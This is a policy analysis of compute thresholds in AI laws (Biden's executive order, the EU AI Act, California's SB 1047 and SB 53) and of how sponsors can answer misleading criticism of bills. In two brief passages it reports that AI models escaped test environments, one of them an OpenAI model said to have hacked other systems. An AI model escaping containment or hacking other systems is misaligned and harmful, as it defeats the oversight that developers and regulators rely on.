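A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as 6 × parameters × tokens, where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which the company released openly in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

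6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

Meta trained its model with nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, but less than half of the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047 and SB 53. The EU would presume that the model poses systemic risk, while neither California bill would cover it. To reach 10^26, Meta would have needed to train a model of the same size on about 41 trillion tokens.

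The thresholds count total operations, which are easy to confuse with a computer's speed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, mistakenly gives the unit as operations per second. Heim and Koessler use the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. A developer would have to run about 10,000 of these chips at full speed for a year to reach 10^26 operations.

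### What the federal order required

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order set an initial threshold of 10^26 operations, with a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and required the department to update these figures regularly.

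Biden required reporting under the Defense Production Act of 1950, so he did not need a new law. The act lets the president demand information from companies to assess whether American industry can support national defence. Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the first companies in January 2024, and in September it proposed a rule requiring regular reports (Federal Register, 2024). The department argued that makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already used AI, so the government needed to know whether the most powerful models would be available, reliable and secure. It also wanted to prepare for enemies using such models to develop weapons.

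Under the proposal, anyone in the United States who carried out a training run above 10^26 operations, or planned one within six months, would have had to notify the department by email each quarter. The same rule would have applied to anyone who acquired a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. Such a cluster could in theory reach 10^26 operations in under 12 days. The department would then have sent questions about security, who held the finished model, and the results of red-team tests, in which people look for a system's flaws. Companies would have had 30 days to answer, and the department would have kept the answers confidential.

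Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". It expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15. The proposal did not require developers to get permission before training or releasing a model.

### How opponents described it

The Republican platform of July 2024 called Biden's order dangerous, said it hindered innovation and promised to repeal it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the Commerce Department had finalized the reporting rule.

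The platform's claim about innovation is a prediction about the whole order. Biden's order also covered civil rights, immigration and the effects of AI on workers, so the claim is weak evidence of what Republicans thought of quarterly reports from a few large companies.

Opponents of AI rules sometimes describe a compute threshold as a licensing scheme or a limit on mathematics. The first description would misrepresent the Commerce proposal, under which a developer could have trained a model of any size as long as it sent in its reports. The second is a frame with some basis in fact, since training consists of arithmetic and the proposal even specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. But the proposal set no maximum, and the word "mathematics" leaves out the thousands of chips and months of work that such a project takes.

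The complaint of overreach is more reasonable. Commerce was using a defence statute to ask about the safety testing of commercial products, and its list of questions was open-ended. Its definition of a company could include a university, although few universities could afford a training run of that size. Someone who thinks Congress should decide such matters has a legal and political objection that lightening the reporting burden would not resolve.

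The objection about startups was wrong for the proposal as it stood, but less clearly wrong for the future. Commerce expected the number of covered companies to grow as the technology advanced, and said only that updating the thresholds "may limit" this growth.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) accurately described the proposal as a "mandatory reporting requirement for the world's leading AI developers and cloud providers". That description was a good answer to talk of licensing, but it came two months after the Republicans had promised to repeal the executive order on AI.

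### Whether computation is a good measure of danger

In 2024, Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known technical case against compute thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Hooker as calling the relationship between computation and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

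One reason is that as researchers find better training methods, developers need fewer operations to reach the same ability. A threshold that once covered the most capable models therefore gradually stops covering new models that are just as capable.

Thresholds based on training compute also leave out the computation that a model uses after training, while it works on a task. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a simulated network that the institute built, which would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. No model the institute tested succeeded until the model had a budget of at least 30 million tokens. Raising that budget would not have changed the amount of computation counted in the model's training.

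*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that using extra computation to run a model below a threshold could make it as powerful as models above it. The effect has limits, since a model as weak as GPT-4 probably could not make good use of 100,000 times its normal amount. Counting this computation towards the threshold would be difficult, because whether a model was covered would then depend on how people used it, which a regulator cannot know in advance.

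Small models can also be more capable than their training computation suggests. A developer can train one on the outputs of a larger model, a method called distillation, or fine-tune an existing model with a small fraction of the original computation. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation would. At the top of that range, a model trained with 10^25 operations would perform like one trained with 2 × 10^26, which is above the American threshold.

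Heim and Koessler accepted that computation is a crude proxy for risk, and that better algorithms would weaken it, though perhaps only gradually. They thought Hooker's paper lacked nuance and misdescribed the existing rules. In their view, regulators should use a threshold as an initial filter to identify which models to examine, and the results of the examination should determine which precautions a developer must take. They judged that Biden's order and the EU AI Act mostly used thresholds this way.

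This is a good answer to the worry that the threshold would catch harmless models, because filing a few reports is a small burden for a large developer. It is less convincing on dangerous models below the threshold, which nobody would examine. Heim and Koessler expected other laws to cover some of these models, and they wanted regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures as the technology changed.

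### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 operations in training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that Anthropic later confirmed that the totals include the training that follows the main run. A commenter there, who had previously guessed 3 × 10^26 for some of these models, thought Anthropic's largest models probably did exceed 10^26.

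If so, SB 53 still covers Anthropic, but the duty to report on each new frontier model would not apply to most of the company's 2026 releases. The law would not cover a competitor that built equally capable models and nothing larger. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and probably covers more of Anthropic's releases. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are equivalent.

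SB 1047 had a similar safeguard until Wiener removed the clause on models of similar performance, which Dean Ball had cited as a reason the bill would reach startups. Legislators similarly narrowed SB 53 the following year by excluding models below the compute threshold, a change that the California State Assembly's analysis lists among those made "to address opposition concerns". In both cases, lawmakers responded to the objection about small companies by relying more on a compute threshold that Hooker expected to become obsolete.

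The early framing may therefore have weakened the laws even where it did not produce lasting opposition. But legislators also had an ordinary reason to prefer a fixed number. A company can calculate in advance how many operations it will use, whereas a "similar performance" standard leaves room for disputes over which tests to use and how to score them.

The disclosure also complicates the latest argument about startups. On 30 November 2026, four days before Kaplan published, David Sacks again criticised the proposed federal threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said it was about 100 times too low because leading models use roughly 10^27. His figure may be right for the very largest models, but most of the 2026 Claude models used less than a tenth of that amount, so raising the threshold to 10^27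 would exempt them.

Sacks's expectation that a fixed threshold will cover more developers over time is better supported. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10^26. Even 165 models would not be "most of Silicon Valley", particularly since one company can make several. The forecast may also be too high if developers keep finding ways to use less computation.

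A fixed threshold can become too low because it covers more companies, and at the same time too high to catch more capable models. Heim and Koessler anticipated both problems and listed reasons to raise thresholds as well as reasons to lower them.

Researchers at the leading companies are already considering another measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the main training run. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI companies pace their work partly by this measure. Kaplan thinks loss is useful for forecasting a model's strength but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't reflect the later training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Outsiders would also find it harder to check than computation, because they would need data from inside the company.

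California may come to rely less on size in deciding which AI developers to regulate. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". This fits Newsom's 2024 complaint that SB 1047 overlooked small models, and makes that complaint look somewhat more sincere than it did when he signed SB 53. But the recommendations followed dozens of incidents in which models escaped their test environments, so he may instead have changed his mind.

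### Who opposed the threshold in each setting

Biden's executive order on AI is a poor test of whether early framing sustains opposition after a proposal is amended, because nobody amended it to meet its critics' objections. It ended because the Republicans, who had promised to repeal it, won the 2024 election.

CSIS traces the high thresholds in later American bills to Biden's executive order, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes incident reporting as a feature of the laws that California, New York and Illinois have since enacted. Two Republican legislators, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which kept the order's threshold for its reporting duties. This suggests that Republicans' hostility to the order did not extend to its threshold, though the prospect of overriding some state laws may have made the threshold easier to accept.

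| Setting | Threshold | What it triggers | Objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Reports to the government | Hooker: a poor guide to risk. Republican platform: the whole order hinders innovation |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Safety tests, risk reduction, incident reports | Arda: too high. Business leaders and three governments mainly opposed the duties |
| SB 1047 | 10^26 and $100 million | Safeguards, audits and possible liability | Andreessen Horowitz: officials could move it. Newsom: misses dangerous small models |
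| SB 53 | 10^26, with the main duties above $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework and reports | Trade associations mainly opposed the duties and state regulation |
| Anthropic's federal draft | 10^25 | Federal safety rules | Sacks: will eventually catch startups |

The 10^26 figure appears in three of these settings and met different opposition in each. Companies and their allies seem to have cared more about the duties that came with the threshold, and about who could change it, than about counting operations. Hooker, Arda and Newsom worried that thresholds would miss models that mattered, which was the opposite of Andreessen Horowitz and Sacks's worry. Raising a threshold to satisfy one side strengthens the other side's objection, so continued opposition to thresholds is not by itself evidence that anyone is still reacting to an early description.

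Sacks's position can be tested. In the October post reproduced by 24/7 Wall St., he wrote that some of the ideas in Anthropic's draft "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". A revenue minimum like the one in SB 53 would do much to limit the draft to those companies without raising the compute threshold. If the draft's backers added one and Sacks still warned about startups, that would be better evidence of lock-in, or of some other motive, than anything in the history of Biden's order.

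## Drafting and communication practices that may reduce the effect

When drafting a bill, sponsors can try to prevent the charge that it stifles innovation, and they can answer the charge once critics have made it. There is little evidence on how to do either, and most of it comes from experiments on rumours, headlines and invented news stories. Nobody appears to have tested experimentally whether the wording of a first draft affects how people judge later ones, so the drafting advice rests on a few cases and on inference.

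| Practice | What it might address | Testing so far |
|---|---|---|
| State who is exempt in the opening lines | People who never learn the bill's limits | None known |
| Use established legal standards | Objections to vagueness; the belief that a bill demands a guarantee | SB 1047, without a comparison |
| Leave out alarming terms | The early frame | SB 1047, without a comparison |
| Consult likely critics first | Substantive objections | Real bills, without a comparison |
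| Publish a dated comparison of versions | News of amendments that never arrives | None known |
| Start a new bill | The early frame, and often the substance too | SB 53, where the duties also changed |
| Prebunking | False claims that sponsors can predict | Experiments, mostly on headlines and health |
| Detailed corrections with a replacement account | A claim's continued influence | Laboratory experiments |
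| Corrections from a critic or the original source | Distrust of the sponsor | Survey experiments on a real law, after it passed |
| Prompt replies | Repetition | Comparisons between laboratory studies |

These practices are unlikely to persuade opponents who want no law at all or who would lose money under every version of the proposal.

### Exemptions, standards and alarming words

California bills begin with a digest written by the legislature's lawyers. For the version of SB 1047 sent to Newsom, they wrote that a developer must have "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown, as defined". A reader has to find the definitions to learn that this duty did not cover small developers or downloaded copies.

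A sponsor can state a bill's limits in its opening lines, even though the sponsor does not control the digest. SB 1047 could have begun: "This act places duties on an AI developer only if it spends more than $100 million on computing to train a model, or at least $10 million to modify one. No agency may lower these amounts." This opening would have addressed Fei-Fei Li's remark about budding coders.

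Reactions to SB 53 suggest that clear limits help a little. Andreessen Horowitz acknowledged that the bill took account of startups but continued to predict that they would suffer. A better test would randomly assign people to read the same bill with the exemptions at the beginning or the end, then ask them whether it covers a startup with ten employees.

Stating limits prominently also has drawbacks. It invites the complaint Newsom made in his veto message, that a law for the largest developers misses dangerous small models, and it ties the sponsor to a threshold that may become outdated. Saying "startups are exempt" would also have been inaccurate, because a startup with enough money to train a frontier model was not exempt.

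Established legal standards can prevent a different misreading. Some critics took "reasonable assurance" to mean a guarantee, even though the bill stated that it was not one. In August it was replaced with "reasonable care", which the law already expects of drivers and which people don't generally understand as a guarantee against accidents. However, Dean Ball found the new standard unclear when applied to AI. An established standard also brings its existing level of required caution, which may be less than the sponsor wanted.

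The case for leaving out an alarming term is strongest when the term has little legal effect. The threat of perjury seems to have been such a term. Perjury convictions are rare, so Wiener would have given up little by leaving it out and would have avoided months of argument about jail.

Renaming a duty without changing it seems to achieve much less. The April text, in the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), replaced the term "positive safety determination" with "limited duty exemption", which was plainer and described the legal effect more accurately. In June, the California Chamber of Commerce still argued that the bill required developers to determine that a model was safe before training it.

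Sponsors also can't stop other people from describing a bill in alarming words. The bill's term was "full shutdown", but within eight days a law firm was calling it a "kill switch". A phrase that worries software developers may also reassure voters. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) lists a "kill switch" among six policies that its focus groups supported.

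### Rewriting the shutdown clause

The version of SB 1047 dated 20 June shows how a small drafting error can make a false reading plausible. It limited the shutdown duty to models "controlled by a developer" only for modified versions, so a critic could argue that developers had to be able to switch off unmodified copies that strangers had downloaded. A clearer clause might have read:

> (a) A developer must be able to promptly stop training a covered model, and to promptly stop running every copy of it, modified or unmodified, that the developer controls.
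>
> (b) This section does not require a developer to shut down a copy that someone else controls, including a copy that another person has downloaded.
>
> (c) A developer controls a copy that it runs on rented computers, and a copy that it has given to an affiliate to avoid this section.

Part (a) applies one limit to every copy. Part (b) rules out the interpretation that Li's argument about open-source AI depended on, and a journalist could quote it without explaining any definitions. The final text of SB 1047 fixed the error in the definition but included nothing like part (b). Part (c) is included because a clear exemption attracts people who want to use it as a loophole.

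The shutdown clause has a political drawback, since part (b) is an admission that the law can do nothing about a dangerous model once its developer has released it. The clause also doesn't address the best open-source objection, that liability would have discouraged Meta from releasing its models openly. *Things I learned making the SB 1047 documentary*, a LessWrong post by a film-maker who interviewed people on both sides, accepts this point.

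The same post calls the kill-switch claim false both when critics made it and after the amendments, which is too confident about the June wording. Supporters who insisted that the text was already clear gave Wiener a reason not to fix the error.

### Before the first draft and between versions

Wiener had time to consult critics. According to the documentary post, he was discussing AI safety by March 2023, and that September he published a bill of intent to attract co-sponsors, five months before he introduced SB 1047. Most people began paying attention only in May 2024. An early draft on a public website will mostly attract people who already care about the subject, so a sponsor has to seek out likely opponents.

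Showing Ball a draft in January might have led Wiener to remove the clause on models of similar performance before anyone could write about it. Ball would still have opposed the bill, but he would have had less to criticize.

Organised critics sometimes drop their opposition when a sponsor meets their objection. CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce's review of that year's legislation, includes AB 1864, a bill on pesticide use near schools. The Chamber moved from opposed to neutral after amendments on 26 June limited the bill to restricted-use pesticides. In October it still listed the bill under the hostile heading "Onerous Pesticide Regulation", though this may just be an old filing label.

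Consultation takes time, favours organisations that have the resources to take part, and doesn't guarantee agreement. The European Commission consulted widely in 2020, and businesses that had asked for looser rules kept asking for them after they saw the proposal. A company may also be passing on someone else's objections. The documentary post attributes Anthropic's middling support for SB 1047 to the competing views of safety-conscious employees and Amazon, which disliked the bill's customer checks. A sponsor who knows where an objection comes from can better judge what an amendment would achieve.

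Keeping people informed is hard once a bill starts to change. LegiScan lists five amended versions of SB 1047 between 5 June and 22 August 2024, but it gives only dates and links, so readers have to compare long documents to see what changed. Calvin's overview of the August amendments was much more useful, but it came out before the new text did, gave the old and new wording for only a few changes, and omitted the correction to the shutdown duty.

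For each change, a better comparison would show the date, the old and new wording, and the criticism that no longer applies. This would take a few hours of staff time per version. The comparison would also have to include changes that made the bill stricter, such as the audits that the Assembly committee added in June. Sponsors may not want to publicize those changes, but a list of only concessions would give critics an easy reason to distrust it. The comparison might have few readers, but its main users would probably be journalists and legislative staff, who pass descriptions on to everyone else.

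When a bill's reputation seems beyond repair, the sponsor can start again with a new one. After the veto, Ball proposed breaking SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protections and transparency (quoted in Astral Codex Ten). SB 53 went some way towards this and met quieter opposition. But its duties were also much weaker (Transformer called it "watered-down"), so it is impossible to tell how much starting again helped. Starting again also left California without a law for another year.

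The blog reports that many supporters had expected the next bill to be harsher because they thought SB 1047 was the best deal the industry would ever get. They were wrong. Starting over with a new bill gives opponents, as well as the sponsor, a second chance to bargain.

### Prebunking or rebuttal

Prebunking, which researchers often call inoculation, prepares people for a misleading claim before they encounter it. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* describes it as combining a warning that someone may try to mislead them with an advance refutation that includes a weakened example of the claim. The paper cites a meta-analysis that found a modest improvement in people's ability to tell true information from false.

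*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, assesses prebunking more favorably. It reports that the effects last at least a week, and three months or more if people get brief reminders. It also cites a review in which prebunking conspiracy theories had larger effects than correcting them later.

Walter and Murphy's 2018 meta-analysis found instead that rebuttals reduced belief more than forewarnings did. *Timing matters when correcting fake news* found a similar result in experiments. Participants saw "true" or "false" tags before, during or after reading headlines. A week later, tags shown after the headline had reduced wrong judgements by 25.3%, and tags shown alongside it had reduced them by 8.6%. Tags shown first increased errors by 6.6% in one experiment and reduced them by 5.7% in another.

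Some of this conflict arises because studies test different interventions. A tag tells people that a headline is false but gives no reason. Inoculation, unlike a bare warning, gives them a counterargument they can use later. Studies also measure different outcomes, with some testing whether people believe a particular claim and others whether they can spot a manipulative technique. These differences probably don't explain all of the conflict. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* finds "little consensus" about which approach works better.

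There are also doubts about whether inoculation improves judgement at all. *Re-examining the bad news game* discusses a reanalysis of experiments on a popular inoculation game. In all but two cases, players became more likely to call any headline false but no better at telling false headlines from true ones. A sponsor who made voters more suspicious this way would also make them doubt the sponsor's own statements. Training does help people recognise manipulation when a researcher asks them to look for it, but Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) found that it helped much less when people were just scrolling (*Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*).

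For a bill, prebunking is useful only against claims that are both predictable and false. Wiener could reasonably have expected in 2025 that someone would say SB 53 covered small startups, and could have explained the revenue threshold first. But in February 2024, the claim that SB 1047 might reach startups was true. Warning people against it would have been misleading, and the sponsor would have looked worse after amending the clause. A claim that becomes false only when the bill is amended has to be corrected afterward.

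Rebuttal is therefore the safer default. Prebunking seems worth adding when a false claim has already appeared in an earlier debate, provided the warning explains the mistake rather than just attacking the people likely to make it.

### What a correction should contain, and who should give it

The Annenberg Public Policy Center summarised the 2017 meta-analysis of corrections as showing that a detailed counter-message works better than labelling a claim wrong. But *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* reports that, in the same body of research, more detailed corrections were also associated with stronger persistence of the misinformation. These are comparisons between experiments, so researchers may have written longer corrections for more stubborn claims. The review also reports that corrections may work 60% less well on real misinformation than on claims that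 researchers invent, so sponsors should expect smaller effects than the laboratory averages.

The most useful detail is probably an explanation that can replace the old belief, as the evidence of arson did in the warehouse experiment. For an amended bill, the amendment provides that explanation: "The February draft could have covered startups, as critics pointed out. Senator Wiener removed that clause by June. The bill now covers only developers who spend more than the amounts in section 1." A critic can accept this without admitting a mistake. Replying "That claim is a lie" offers no replacement for the old belief, and it is untrue for anyone who had read the February draft.

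Who delivers a correction may matter more than how it is worded. *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (Berinsky, 2015) tested this using the death-panel rumour about the Affordable Care Act, two months after the Act became law. Participants read a news story containing the rumour, either alone or with one of three corrections. The first correction quoted medical and retirement organisations, the second added a Republican senator, and the third added a Democratic congressman instead. A comparison group read nothing.

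Among the 876 people who passed attention checks, 57% of the comparison group rejected the rumour, according to MIT News. The figure was 60% after either the non-partisan or the Democratic correction, and 69% after the Republican one. The Republican senator's correction worked best among supporters of both parties, so party loyalty alone does not explain the result. People seem to have found him credible because he had no obvious reason to defend the law.

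The corrections did less to restore support for the law. Support was 51% in the comparison group and 42% among people who read only the rumour, a gap that could be due to chance. The Republican and non-partisan corrections raised support modestly, but support was lowest among those who read the Democratic one. After a week, the differences in belief were no longer statistically significant, although the Republican correction still did slightly better.

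These results are more relevant to the dispute over AI bills than most, because they concern a real law and an argument people had already heard. But the rumour had never been true, and Congress had already voted. The Republican senator, John Isakson, was an unlikely ally of the law, but he was not a critic of its provision on end-of-life care, which he had helped to draft.

A sponsor can look for critics who acknowledge the amendments, even if they still oppose the bill. Zoe Lofgren's letter of 19 August 2024, which praised the amendments to SB 1047 but still opposed it, was more believable than anything from the office of Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor. Wiener could have sent it to OpenAI and everyone else who went on citing Lofgren's older letter. However, the sponsor must also circulate the critic's remaining objections, and some sponsors will be unwilling to do that.

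The main argument for replying quickly is that repetition can strengthen a claim. The documentary post traces similar talking points from Andreessen Horowitz to Li, then to members of Congress and Nancy Pelosi. Similar wording doesn't prove copying, but each new speaker gave the next one a more prominent name to cite. In Berinsky's second experiment, merely rereading the rumour in a memory question made people less likely to reject it. However, it isn't clear that replies should avoid mentioning the rumour. In the same experiment, a story that only described the law correctly did no better than one that also included the rumour.

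Replying quickly to critics can clarify a bill, but speed also causes errors, which give opponents a new and better complaint. *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), which the senator's office published on the date of OpenAI's letter, described the shutdown duty in passing as applying to a model "that's in your possession". That phrase states the limit better than the bill's digest did. But in his July reply to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, Wiener wrongly said that the state could sue only after a catastrophe.

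### What the AI message tests measured

Advocates have begun testing which descriptions of AI risk appeal to the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans that October on 18 messages, three for each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly selected messages and picked the most and least compelling. This forced them to choose, whereas on a rating scale they might have rated every message highly.

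Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, and those about existential risk scored lowest. The theme mattered more than the style of the message. The mental health average was based on only three examples, and one badly received line, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, lowered it.

The ranking is of little use for deciding how to defend a bill. It shows which messages people preferred, not whether any message changed their opinion, and respondents did not have to weigh the messages against a warning about startups. SB 1047 was also not about jobs or children, so a sponsor who led with those themes because they scored well would have misdescribed the bill. The theme that fits SB 1047 is weapons, which scored higher than existential risk.

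In July and August 2026, Engagious tested longer scripts with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial as they listened to show their reactions. Conservatives were more receptive to specific measures, such as incident reports and government tests, than to the idea of "more regulation". Participants supported the six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk.

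In Engagious's first round of testing, the safety script cited warnings from the heads of AI companies, which convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. For the second round, the firm replaced the warnings with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and it reported a "sizable persuasive effect". This fits the general advice to use concrete detail, but the firm also rewrote other parts of the script, and its summary gives no scores or sample sizes. Participants found an opposing script weak, but the weak arguments the firm lists are promises about health, food and tutoring. The result therefore does not show how the safety script would do against the argument that rules ruin startups.

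Both tests rely largely on how people react to a message, which can be a poor guide to whether it persuades them. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* notes that liking a message and being persuaded by it often, but not always, go together. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* gives an example from the pandemic. Participants in pre-tests rated several messages as more persuasive than a standard one, but across three studies, none of the four messages taken forward from the pre-tests consistently changed people's intentions more than the standard one did.

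Experience is not a reliable substitute for testing. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) describes a study of 172 campaign messages on 21 issues, in which political professionals predicted the effects no better than laypeople. Neither group did much better than chance, according to Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin*. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, academics and practitioners did predict the effects of seven messages better than laypeople, but every group overestimated how well the messages would work. It is therefore also unsafe to assume that the critics' phrase "strangling innovation" was devastating, or that "light-touch" was a good reply, just because it sounded that way.

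A useful test would randomly assign people to a sponsor's message or to no message, show both groups the opponents' best argument, and ask about the actual bill a week later. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes experiments on 7,867 adults that included a no-message group and measured support for policies. But all its messages concerned bias in AI, and participants answered immediately after reading.

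### Concessions that win nobody over

The most serious objection to this advice is that sponsors may give up useful protections to satisfy people who misread the bill. Eleveld and Jaisimha thought this had happened to SB 1047. They compared the August version to a law under which the state could sue an offshore driller only after an oil spill. They hoped later laws would build on the bill if it passed, but feared legislators would think they had already dealt with AI.

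They exaggerated, since the state could still have sued over an imminent threat, but their general worry is sound. Lofgren dropped some of her arguments and Anthropic moved to cautious support, so Astral Codex Ten also goes too far in doubting that any opponent ever changed their mind. Still, most of the organised opposition kept its position while the bill's enforcement became weaker.

It helps to distinguish clarifications from concessions. The shutdown clause needed clarifying, and clarifying it gave up nothing Wiener wanted to keep. Delaying the state's power to sue over unsafe practices was a concession. If critics have misread an important provision, the sponsor should reword it before considering whether to remove it. If they have read it correctly and dislike it, the sponsor can ask what they would do in return for a change. Anthropic said in advance which changes could win its support,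 and the Chamber formally moved to neutral on the pesticide bill. Opponents who won't say what they would do in return may still be right about the provision, but the sponsor should not expect an amendment to stop their criticism.

### Objections that are not about framing

A sponsor who has learned about framing effects may attribute too much of the opposition to them. This would have been a serious mistake with SB 1047, because better publicity would not have answered several of the objections to the bill. Andreessen Horowitz ran a misleading campaign, but it also correctly explained in August what was wrong with the shutdown definition. The documentary post describes founders who were sincerely worried about open source, and critics such as Gabriel Weil who thought the bill did not go far enough.

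Sometimes people disagree about the risks a bill addresses rather than its contents. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) concluded after the veto that supporters and opponents mostly shared the goals of innovation and safety, but disagreed about how likely and imminent various harms were. Someone who thinks an AI-assisted biological attack is decades away can understand every clause of SB 1047 and still find it premature. Only evidence about the risk could change that person's mind, and such evidence might reasonably change the sponsor's mind too.

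One safeguard is to check each objection against the current text before deciding how to respond. If the text contradicts the objection, the sponsor should publish a correction. If the text supports it, the sponsor has to amend the provision or defend it. The sponsor should answer objections based on predictions with evidence, and those based on different values with an argument. A communications team should not sort the objections alone, because it will tend to treat them as communications problems.

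### Honest explanation and manipulation

Opponents can also use all of these methods, including prebunking a sponsor's reassurances, recruiting an unlikely messenger and replying within the hour. *Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies*, a meta-analysis, found that telling people a policy does not work reduces support about as much as evidence that it works increases it. Testing also costs money, and the opponents in this dispute had more of it.

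Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, argues that treating all persuasion as manipulation insults the voters who are persuaded, since facts and evidence do persuade people. *Schumpeter's picture of economic and political institutions* distinguishes open from hidden influence. A judge knows that a lawyer is trying to win and can allow for it, even if some of the lawyer's arguments are slippery. An advertiser who appeals mainly to emotion, without making it clear that they are trying to persuade, gives the audience less chance to resist.

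A speaker can be open about wanting to defeat a bill and still misdescribe it. An honest description also has to match the bill's text at the time, and it should include the fact most likely to change the listener's mind. The Chamber of Commerce's poll on SB 1047 misdescribed the bill as fining small startups and left out safety. Wiener's statement that the state could sue only after a catastrophe also did not match the text, and neither would a campaign that presented the bill as protection for jobs.

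Accurate descriptions can be frightening, as with a bill about biological weapons or a law that could cause a founder to lose their company, so emotion is a poor test of whether a message is fair. A more practical test is whether the message would still persuade people who could read the clause it describes and the other side's best reply. The question that Ball and the AI Policy Institute wrote together came close to passing this test, because each had to accept the other's description of the bill.
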